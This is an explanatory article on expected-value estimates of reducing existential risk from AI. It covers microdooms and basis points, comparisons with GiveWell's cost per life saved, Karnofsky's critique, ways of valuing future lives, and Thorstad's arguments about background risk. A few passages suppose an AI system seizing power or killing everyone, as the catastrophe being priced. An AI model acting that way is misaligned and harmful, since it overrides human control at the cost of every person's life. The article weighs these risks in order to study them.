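# Expected-value estimates of reducing AI existential risk, and the case against taking them literally

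## What an expected-value estimate of AI risk reduction is

Some researchers and donors think that, within decades or sooner, artificial intelligence could kill everyone or put humanity permanently under the control of systems whose aims nobody chose. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to prevent this. An expected-value estimate of AI risk reduction is a calculation of how much good a sum of money or a career does by making such a catastrophe slightly less likely. The result is usually a figure, such as dollars per life saved, that a donor can compare with the figures for other charities.

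Most people who make these calculations come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. A few lines of arithmetic can make an AI safety grant look dozens of times better than the best-documented health charities, but most of the numbers used are guesses.

### Expected value and the units of risk

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, illustrates this with two drugs. The first gives 60% of patients an extra year of good life and does nothing for the rest, so its expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 years per patient. The second gives 40% of patients two extra years each, but the other 60% lose half a year each, so its expected value is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5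 years. If the drugs cost the same, the first is the better choice. Each patient who takes it gains either a year or nothing, but the average gain across thousands of patients will be very close to 0.6 years.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would also qualify, even if nobody died in setting it up. Writers draw the line in different places, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. This matters for expected-value estimates because the deaths in an extinction are easy to count, but there is no obvious way to put a number on the loss from a permanent tyranny.

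Hardly anyone believes that a single grant reduces existential risk by a whole percentage point, so people in the field use smaller units. A basis point, a term from finance, is 0.01 percentage point, or a probability of 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. Both units measure absolute changes, so a fall in risk from 20% to 19.99% is one basis point, and so is a fall from 70% to 69.99%.

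*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post that estimates what one more researcher achieves, calculates that averting one microdoom corresponds to saving about 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive. The discussion under the post raises another use for the unit. Someone who expects 10^20 people to live in the future and someone who expects 10^40 will never agree on what survival is worth, but they can still compare two projects by the number of microdooms each averts.

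### The formula, and one example

Nearly every estimate is a version of the same formula:

**value of a grant = (change in the probability of catastrophe × value lost in a catastrophe) − cost**

The change in probability is the probability of catastrophe without the grant minus the probability with it. It is based on somebody's judgement of how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that likelihood the grant would remove. To estimate the value lost, estimators count the people who would die, and some also count the people who would then never be born. They take the cost from the grant's budget.

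Suppose a donor spends $100 million on AI safety research, and the research lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000, so the cost is $125 per expected life saved.

The formula also subtracts the cost of the grant, so lives and dollars must be in the same unit. A donor who would pay $5,000 to save a life values 800,000 lives at $4 billion, which leaves $3.9 billion after the cost of the grant. Many people skip this step and quote the cost per life saved.

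The calculation looks as though it has three inputs. Written out in full, it has at least seven:

| Input | Figure in the example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the grant | $100 million | Known to the donor |
| Fall in extinction risk | One basis point | Guess |
| People alive | 8 billion | Count, good to within a few percent |
| Share of them who would die | All | Guess about the kind of catastrophe |
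| Date of the catastrophe | Within the lifetimes of people now alive | Guess |
| Harm done by the research | None | Guess |
| Weight given to people not yet born | Zero | Moral choice |

The estimate depends most on the fall in extinction risk, which is also the hardest input to check. If the research reduces the risk by one microdoom instead of one basis point, the same $100 million saves 8,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, a hundred times the cost per life. Nobody could tell afterwards which reduction had occurred, because there is only one outcome to observe, and the world's survival is almost equally likely in both cases.

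The phrase "lives saved" can also mislead readers into thinking that the grant in the example rescues 800,000 identifiable people. The grant actually has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and survival for everybody, and otherwise has no effect on that outcome.

### The benchmark: GiveWell's cost per life saved

Whether $125 is cheap depends on what else the money could do. The usual comparison is with GiveWell, an American nonprofit that looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply and directs donors' money to them. GiveWell (2024) typically estimates that grants to its top charities cost an average of $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved. The newest averages, for grants from 2022 to 2024, run from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. GiveWell (2021), on a page last updated in November 2025, rounds these up to the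 nearest $500 because it does not think its models are precise enough for finer figures. These costs are very low by the standards of rich countries. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* notes that the British government will typically spend up to about a million dollars to save a life.

The imaginary AI grant looks 24 to 44 times as good as that benchmark. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to programmes around the world in its 2025 reporting year, and it estimates that these will save an additional 86,000 lives. The imaginary grant would save more than nine times as many in expectation, with less than a quarter of the money.

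The two prices per life rest on very different evidence, though. GiveWell has published the steps behind one of its estimates, for a charity that gives children in Nigeria preventive malaria medicine:

1. A monthly course of the medicine costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. Children need 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season, so the money protects 498 children.
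3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill about 4.1 children a year in the protected population, which includes some older children who benefit because the disease spreads less.
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would fall in the season that the medicine covers.
5. Academic studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of them, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Other funders will respond to the donation by moving some of their own money elsewhere, which brings the total down to 1.0.

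This is an expected-value estimate too, and parts of it are uncertain. GiveWell calls the 70% a rough estimate, and the allowance for other funders is a judgement about how people will behave. But the cost of delivery comes from records, the death rate from mortality data and the 46% from studies of the medicine, so people can check these figures. The AI example replaces steps two to six with a single figure, "one basis point", which is not based on any study of past extinctions averted.

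### Who makes these estimates, and why

A donor who cares only about people alive today can use the formula above as it stands. Many of its users would also count future people because they accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present, mainly because so many people may live in it. They would add the loss of those future lives to the 8 billion deaths, which raises the value of preventing extinction.

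The practical reason for these estimates is that some funders support both kinds of work and have to divide their money between them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion and has funded AI safety work since 2015 (Coefficient Giving 2025). It is also one of the biggest backers of the malaria programmes on the other side of the comparison, and has promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028 (Otis Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). A common unit would be useful to such a funder, although Coefficient Giving considers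 formal cost-effectiveness analysis "less illuminating" for individual grants against catastrophic risks.

The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, used donations to make small grants, often to individuals with early-stage projects. In its last years it mostly funded work on AI risk. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which introduces its successor. Its managers closed it in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders had moved into the field and that the managers saw better uses for their own time.

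### The goal and the method

The best-known criticism of this style of reasoning is GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, written in 2011 by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He called it explicit expected-value (EEV) reasoning and described it as an argument in two steps. First, someone estimates the value of a dollar spent on a programme. They admit that the estimate is "extremely rough and unreliable", but treat it as the expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. Then, to be cautious, they suppose that the charity wastes 75% of its money, multiply the estimate by a quarter, and find that the result is still excellent.

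One of Karnofsky's examples came from a 2010 exchange in which Will Crouch (now the philosopher William MacAskill) defended a deworming charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Crouch argued that even if the other 26% achieved nothing, the cost per year of healthy life would rise from $3.40 to $3.40 / 0.74, or about $4.60, which would still beat most alternatives, so a donor could recommend the charity without looking into the rest of its work. Another example was the view that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best to support, because the human race is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would put them ahead.

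The extinction argument makes a stronger claim than the calculation with the $100 million grant. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the probability still matters a great deal, because the grant has to avert at least 2.5 microdooms to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that it does. "Any imaginable probability" is enough only when the value of survival is so large that the expected value stays high despite any realistic doubt about the grant.

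Karnofsky objected that EEV reasoning "does not incorporate a systematic preference for better-grounded estimates over rougher estimates". He asked readers to imagine that they can certainly save a child drowning in front of them by ruining a $1,000 suit, and that at the same moment they make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Expected value alone would favor funding the research. He proposed combining every estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed about the action's value before seeing the estimate, so that rough estimates count for less.

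Readers of this dispute often confuse the question of whether donors should maximise expected value at all with the question of whether a written formula is a good way to find the option with the highest expected value.

Whether to maximise expected value is a question about goals. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million people has the same expected value as saving 10 people for certain, so someone who maximises expected lives saved must be indifferent between them. Many people would choose to save the 10 for certain, and better data about the probabilities would not change their minds.

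The question about the formula concerns measurement. A donor can aim to maximise expected positive impact and still think that a product of five guesses is a poor guide to it. Similarly, a chess player who wants the move with the best chance of winning may trust trained judgement over a hand calculation that goes wrong at the fourth move. Karnofsky took this position, and he addressed his advice to people who share the donor's aim. GiveWell's later post *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* kept the goal in its title and set out the shortcomings of formal estimates. Today GiveWell calculates a cost per life saved and also weighs things the calculation leaves out, such as how well an organisation would cope with unexpected events.

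Each question needs its own arguments. Decision theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, a person should always pick the option with the highest expected value. Citing that theorem in defense of the $125 figure does not answer Karnofsky, because the theorem is not evidence for the basis point. Even if the basis point is a guess, a small chance of saving everyone could still be worth a lot.

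## How the value of preventing extinction is put into a number

The dollar value of a small reduction in extinction risk depends on which people are counted and how much each life is worth. Estimators have taken four main approaches, which value a one-basis-point reduction at anywhere from a few billion dollars to more than the world economy could produce in a billion years. The estimates differ because of whom they count and how they value lives, while the evidence about AI is the same throughout.

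### People alive now, at a charity's price

The lowest price comes from counting only people alive now and valuing each of them at what a good charity needs to save one:

**7 billion people × $5,000 × 0.0001 = $3.5 billion**

A commenter called Khorton gave this answer in 2021, when someone asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars they would trade for a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) lists it with several others. With today's 8 billion people, Khorton's answer comes to $4 billion, as in the example of the $100 million grant.

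This is a break-even price, so a donor who pays less for a basis point saves more lives than the same money would save through malaria nets. The discussion of the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes a similar figure of $234 billion for a whole percentage point, which is 1% of 7.8 billion lives at $3,000 each.

Counting lives saved rather than years of life saved makes extinction prevention look slightly better. Malaria charities mostly save young children, who have most of their lives ahead of them, but an extinction would kill people of every age. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) puts the average loss at about 40 years per person. A donor who counted years would get a somewhat lower break-even price, but not nearly ten times lower.

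### People alive now, at a government's price

Governments price lives much higher. The value of a statistical life is the sum that a group of people will together pay to prevent one expected death among them. American agencies estimate it mainly from wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year, then 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million for a risk that kills one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

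At this price, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth $8 trillion for the world's 8 billion people. But no government budgets for the whole world. For the 330 million people of the United States, the same reduction is worth $330 billion.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the calculation with much more cautious inputs. They wrote it as a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection that Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their sum runs as follows:

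1. Over a decade, the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points.
2. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
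5. The benefit arrives only after ten years, and a discount rate of 7% a year cuts it to $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

The arithmetic is correct. The package costs less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test, and each basis point of risk reduction is worth about $65 billion to Americans. Roughly 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans who are already alive, and their share, worth $517 billion, still exceeds the cost. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

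Most of these inputs come from official statistics or standard government practice, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk does not. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The 0.1 points also cover three dangers at once. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the risk reduction comes from that part, so readers cannot tell whether the AI spending would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies the same method to AI alone and arrives at spending of at least 1% of US output a year in most scenarios.

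### A steady population, discounted

Both methods count only, or mostly, people who are already alive. The simplest way to bring in later generations is to assume that the population stays at N for ever, that a year of one person's life is worth X dollars, and that each year counts for a fraction d less than the year before it. The value of the whole future is then

**N × X × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …] = N × X / d**

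The discount rate d can stand for caring less about later people, or for a yearly chance of extinction that nobody can do anything about. NunoSempere used this formula to answer the same forum question in 2021, with two sets of inputs:

- 7 billion people, $5,000 and a 5% discount rate: 0.0001 × 7 billion × $5,000 / 0.05 = **$70 billion**
- 10 billion people, $10,000 and a 3% discount rate: 0.0001 × 10 billion × $10,000 / 0.03 = **$333 billion**

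Both sums are correct. Dividing by 5% is equivalent to counting 20 years of the world's life at full value and ignoring the rest, and dividing by 3% to counting 33 years. Lower rates count far more of the future, so with the first set of inputs, the price of a basis point rises from $70 billion at 5% to $350 billion at 1%, $3.5 trillion at 0.1% and $35 trillion at 0.01%. As d approaches zero, the price grows without limit. For a planner who hardly discounts at all, the forum answer also gives a price of $100 trillion, using the second set of inputs at 0.01%.

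X also has to be the value of one year of one person's life, because the formula adds N × X for every year. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes the $70 billion as based on the standards of near-term charity, but GiveWell's $5,000 is the cost of saving a whole life. If the person saved lives another 50 years, each year costs $100, and the $70 billion falls to $1.4 billion. That is less than the $3.5 billion for people alive now, because a 5% discount rate makes all future years worth the equivalent of only 20. The published figures hold only if a single year of life is worth $5,000 or $10,000. Many people would accept that value, but it is much more than malaria charities pay for a year of life.

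### Astronomical value

Other estimators drop the discount and ask how many people could ever live. Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once. For people who existed as computer simulations, Bostrom assumed 10^42 operations per second for each star and 10^17 for a human brain, which gives 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 simulated people.

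Bostrom treated these numbers as the lives lost for each century that humanity delays settling the supercluster, and converted them to losses per second of over 10^13 biological lives or about 10^29 simulated ones. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so the second figure should be nearer 3 × 10^28, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

Never settling the galaxies would be far worse than settling them late, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could cause or prevent is tiny by comparison. Lowering existential risk therefore matters more than hurrying, despite the losses from delay. Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so one basis point is worth about 100,000 years.

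Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many lives the whole future could hold. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 more people can live. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 100 million lives. A second estimate, which allows for space settlement and simulated minds, is 10^52 lives. Bostrom gave this estimate a 1% chance of being right and concluded that lowering risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. The product of the inputs is actually 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30, so his figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his argument, because either number is far larger than anything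 a donor might compare it with.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use smaller numbers in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. The paper starts from six scenarios for the size of that future. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with 10 billion lives per century, for a total of 10^14 lives. In the largest, digital minds fill the Milky Way, and the total is 10^45.

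The largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously determines the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives by itself, while a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and say that any reasonable estimate is at least that high. They also give a low estimate of 10^18, and a restricted estimate of 10^14 for readers who give no chance to space settlement or digital minds.

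All these totals depend on the assumption that if humanity survives the present dangers, it will also survive later ones. A continuing risk of extinction would make the totals smaller.

The table below compares the methods and prices each future life at $5,000, a conversion that neither Bostrom nor Greaves and MacAskill make.

| Who counts, and at what price | Value of one basis point |
|---|---|
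| 7 billion people alive now, $5,000 each | $3.5 billion |
| Americans, with Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs | $65 billion |
| A steady world population, discounted at 5% or 3% | $70 billion or $333 billion |
| 10^14 future lives, $5,000 each | $50 trillion |
| 10^24 future lives, $5,000 each | $5 × 10^23 |
| 10^52 future lives, $5,000 each | $5 × 10^51 |

The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth half a year of that output on the restricted estimate and 5 billion years of it on the main estimate.

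### The same AI assumptions under each valuation

Greaves and MacAskill apply their three population estimates to AI safety. They write that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at 1–10%. They use 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that risk by at least 1% of its value. The spending then lowers existential risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001 percentage points. Since $1 billion is ten million times $100, each $100 lowers the risk by 10^-12.

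For comparison, they assume that saving a life with malaria nets costs about $4,000, which is 0.025 lives per $100. The first row of this table applies their AI assumptions to the 8 billion people alive now, a calculation they did not make themselves.

| Lives that count | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety | Compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (alive now) | 0.008 | About a third as good |
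| 10^14 (restricted) | 100 | 4,000 times as good |
| 10^18 (low) | 1 million | 40 million times as good |
| 10^24 (main) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as good |

The published results for the three estimates match the inputs. From the first row to the last, the estimated value of the same research program, run by the same people, goes from less than that of malaria nets to 40 trillion times as much, without any new information about AI.

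Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The evidence on asteroids is better, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth and what it costs to search for them. But on the restricted estimate, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, further asteroid detection saves 0.00003 lives per $100 and strengthening health systems against pandemics saves 0.02. Both save fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets. On that estimate, AI safety is the only one of the three current opportunities that supports the argument, and it has the least evidence behind it.

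Greaves and MacAskill also work out what a sceptic would have to believe to favour malaria nets over AI safety. If there are 10^14 future lives, the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on AI safety saves an expected 0.001 lives, far fewer than $100 spent on malaria nets. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they accept that the issue is contentious. Most people who follow AI would probably agree that 0.001% is too low for the risk. How much of the risk a billion dollars would remove is much less certain, and a sceptic can put most of the doubt there.

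### The premise about people who never exist

Bostrom's totals are a reason to prevent extinction only if it is bad when happy people never come into existence. The total view in population ethics implies that it is bad, because an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, and a happy life adds well-being even if no one would have missed it. On this view, human extinction loses the value of every life that would have followed.

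Philosophers who hold person-affecting views reject this. They think, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who is never conceived cannot be worse off. For them, extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian of this kind, extinction in 2003 would have meant the loss of 40 years from each of 6 billion lives. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

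Bostrom then added that if there is even a 1% chance that people alive today will live long enough to share in a settled cosmos, perhaps for billions of years, the stakes for them could be astronomical too. But these people are also dying of old age, so they would want the technology quickly as well as safely. Someone who holds a person-affecting view would therefore have to weigh speed against safety, while someone who holds the total view would always choose safety.

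Greaves and MacAskill have a different reply, specific to AI. An AI system that seized power might go on to settle the galaxy with huge numbers of AI workers, whose lives could matter morally. A dictator who used AI to rule forever might want a large human population. In either case, many people or other beings will exist whatever happens, and AI safety work affects how well their lives go. Many person-affecting views can accept that as a reason for action. This reply works for those outcomes, but not for one in which AI kills everyone and leaves no such beings behind. The 0.1% in the calculation covers both kinds of catastrophe, with no breakdown of how much of the risk comes from each.

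The astronomical figures also need a discount rate of almost exactly zero. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument fails with even a modest preference for benefits that come sooner. Bostrom thought the conclusion would survive some discounting, but at a constant rate of 1% a year, 10^38 lives that begin 10,000 years from now count for about two millionths of one life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting because they think a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

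Some people accept both the total view and a zero rate but still resist the conclusion because they reject fanaticism, the philosophers' term for letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Others doubt the multiplication. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*, a forum post, multiplies a typical funder's threshold by an expected future of 1.40 × 10^52 lives and gets 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. Its author once believed results like this one but no longer does.

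### What the smaller figures can establish

Someone who rejects the premise about future people can still have good reason to pay for AI safety. Counting only people alive today, and using GiveWell's estimate of what it costs to save a life, removing a basis point of extinction risk is a better buy than malaria nets if it costs less than about $4 billion. Using the value the US government places on a life, the limit is $65 billion even with cautious inputs. Whether any real project meets either limit depends on facts about AI and research, so people can debate it without first settling population ethics.

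Shulman and Thornley think governments should use only arguments from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which citizens pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. They object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If it is overwhelmingly bad for future generations never to exist, a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. Voters would remove a government that cut pensions and medical care to fund such policies. Shulman and Thornley believe that a government that consistently followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first.

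Cost-benefit analysis based on present lives leaves out benefits to the long-run future. A refuge that would help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe would fail such a test because it does little for most people alive now, even though it has great value for the long-run future. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to want such things, and that governments then spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay.

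The smaller figures can also imply that reducing extinction risk isn't worth the money. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs $10 billion. That is too much for a donor who counts only people alive now and could fund malaria nets instead, but it is well within what the US government should spend to protect Americans, and a longtermist would readily pay it.

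### Two prices for one life

Comparing AI safety with other causes requires using the same dollar value for a life on both sides. The gap between $4 billion and $65 billion makes this easy to get wrong. An advocate might value the lives that AI safety saves at $10 million each, find that the benefits are 20 times the costs, and conclude that a donor should move money from malaria to AI. But at $10 million per life, a malaria net program that saves a life for $5,000 produces benefits of 2,000 times its costs. When both sides use the same value, it cancels out, and the better option is the one that saves more lives per dollar.

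Shulman and Thornley's package shows how much this matters. It costs $400 billion and saves 181,500 American lives, or about $2.2 million per life. The US government already pays more than that to save a life through safer roads and cleaner air. Counting the whole world, a fall of 0.1 points in the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. With the 0.5-point fall that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the cost is $16,000 per life, still about three times what GiveWell's charities need. The package therefore easily meets the standard a government applies to its own spending, but not the one a donor applies when choosing between charities. Particular measures in the package may do much better than the average, but they cannot be identified from these totals.

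Shulman and Thornley wrote about government policy and never claimed to compare their package with malaria nets, so none of this is a criticism of them. It is a mistake, though, to treat their $646 billion as a measure of what a donor should be willing to pay.

NunoSempere suspects that people have overvalued longtermist projects by confusing what something is worth with what one should pay for it. Good headphones improved NunoSempere's work and mood enough to be worth at least $6,000, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so it would be silly to pay $6,000 for them. In the same way, reducing existential risk by a basis point may be worth $3.5 billion or $50 trillion, but a donor should still look for the cheapest way to do it. A donor who has already decided to spend a fixed budget on existential risk doesn't need to know the value of a life, only how much risk each project removes per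 dollar.

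## How later risks shrink the value of surviving this century

The astronomical estimates assume that later centuries will be safe. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad drops that assumption, and most of the estimated value disappears. He grants the total view and the rule of maximising expected value for the sake of argument, so longtermists cannot attribute the disagreement to ethics.

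Many longtermists believe both that existential risk this century is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad challenges this combination, arguing that the higher the risk, the weaker the case for astronomical value. He uses a figure of 20% for the risk this century. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction.

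### One century's value at most

His starting model comes from Ord and has four premises:

1. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
2. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r.
3. Every catastrophe is an extinction, and nothing of value follows it.
4. A project can lower the risk in the present century only.

Humanity gets the value of this century if it survives it, which has probability 1 − r. It gets the value of the next if it survives both, and so on:

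**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

The calculation is the same as for a steady, discounted population, with the risk of extinction as the discount rate. The whole future is worth four centuries at a risk of 20% per century, and 999 centuries at 0.1%.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings the century itself, worth v, and then a future that faces the same risks as before and so is worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, and the gain is

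**f × r × v/r = f × v**

The risk per century, r, cancels out because a higher r means more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects exactly offset each other. Since f, the fraction of this century's risk that a project removes, cannot exceed 1, even a project that made this century perfectly safe would add only one century's value, whether the risk had been 20% or 0.2%.

A one-basis-point cut is absolute, so it removes a smaller fraction of a larger risk. If r is 20%, the cut removes 0.0005 of the risk and is worth 0.0005v. If r is 0.2%, the same cut is worth 0.05v, a hundred times as much. In economics, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches the parallel result that a greater danger of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

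If v is 10 billion lives, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use for a century on Earth, reducing the risk by one basis point saves 5 million lives, worth $25 billion at $5,000 each. Under their restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, the same reduction was worth $50 trillion. If we replace that estimate with one based on a constant 20% risk and keep their assumptions about AI spending, AI safety goes from 4,000 times as good as malaria nets to about twice as good.

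### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the most promising way out is to drop the assumption that risk stays constant. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that technological civilisations either learn to limit their new powers or destroy themselves.

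Suppose that risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century then brings v plus a future worth 999v, so reducing this century's risk by one basis point is worth 0.0001 × 1,000v = 0.1v, or a billion lives. That is 200 times as much as under a constant 20% risk.

Both the length of the dangerous period and the level of risk afterwards matter. This table applies Thorstad's general formula to one basis point, with a 20% risk in each dangerous century:

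| Dangerous centuries, counting this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01v | 0.1v | 1v |
| 2 | 0.008v | 0.08v | 0.8v |
| 10 | 0.002v | 0.014v | 0.13v |
| 50 | 0.0005v | 0.0005v | 0.0005v |

(In Thorstad's own example, a 10% cut in this century's risk with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, his text gives a gain of 160 centuries. His formula and table give 16.)

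In the bottom row, the later risk makes no difference because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving until then. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they spend and would do better to enjoy the time left.

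He also tries relaxing the other premises. If a project cuts risk by 10% in every century, the gain at 20% risk is still only five-ninths of a century's value. Growth in value per century helps more. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a basis point at 20% risk is worth 0.0025v, and if it grows with the square of that number, 0.0225v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, the basis point is worth 0.3v, which is more than in the 0.1v example, even without any fall in risk. The cap of one century's value therefore depends as much on the first premise as on the second. But the cubic figure assumes that the expansion starts at once. At 20% risk per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries, so a late start would lose most of the gain.

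### Three mistakes, and a published estimate recalculated

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) looks for the same omissions in published calculations. He starts with Bostrom's claim that removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk is worth 100 million lives, because Earth could hold 10^16 more people over a billion years. Thorstad objects that this counts cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time in those billion years, while people today can mostly affect the risk in their own and nearby centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' figure for this century. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the expected number of future lives would fall from Bostrom's 10^16 to 4 billion.

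Bostrom could reply that he meant this century's risk and expected later centuries to be safe. That assumption, known as the time of perils hypothesis, would make the arithmetic correct, but he gives no argument for it in the calculation.

The mistake Thorstad calls ignoring background risk is to value the removal of one danger as if there were no others. His example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it costs to prevent extinction by engineered or natural disease:

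1. A $250 billion programme removes 1% of the biological risk.
2. One of their three models puts that risk at 0.005% to 0.014% per century.
3. If humanity survives, 10 billion people live on Earth for a million years, so 10^16 years of life are at stake. The programme therefore costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved.
4. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000.
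5. He then assumes that the programme lowers biological risk in this century only, and the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so the programme goes from more cost-effective than malaria nets to hundreds of times less. With a total risk of 1% per century, step 4 changes nothing and step 5 gives $1,800 to $5,000, which is still about 18 to 50 times the benchmark.

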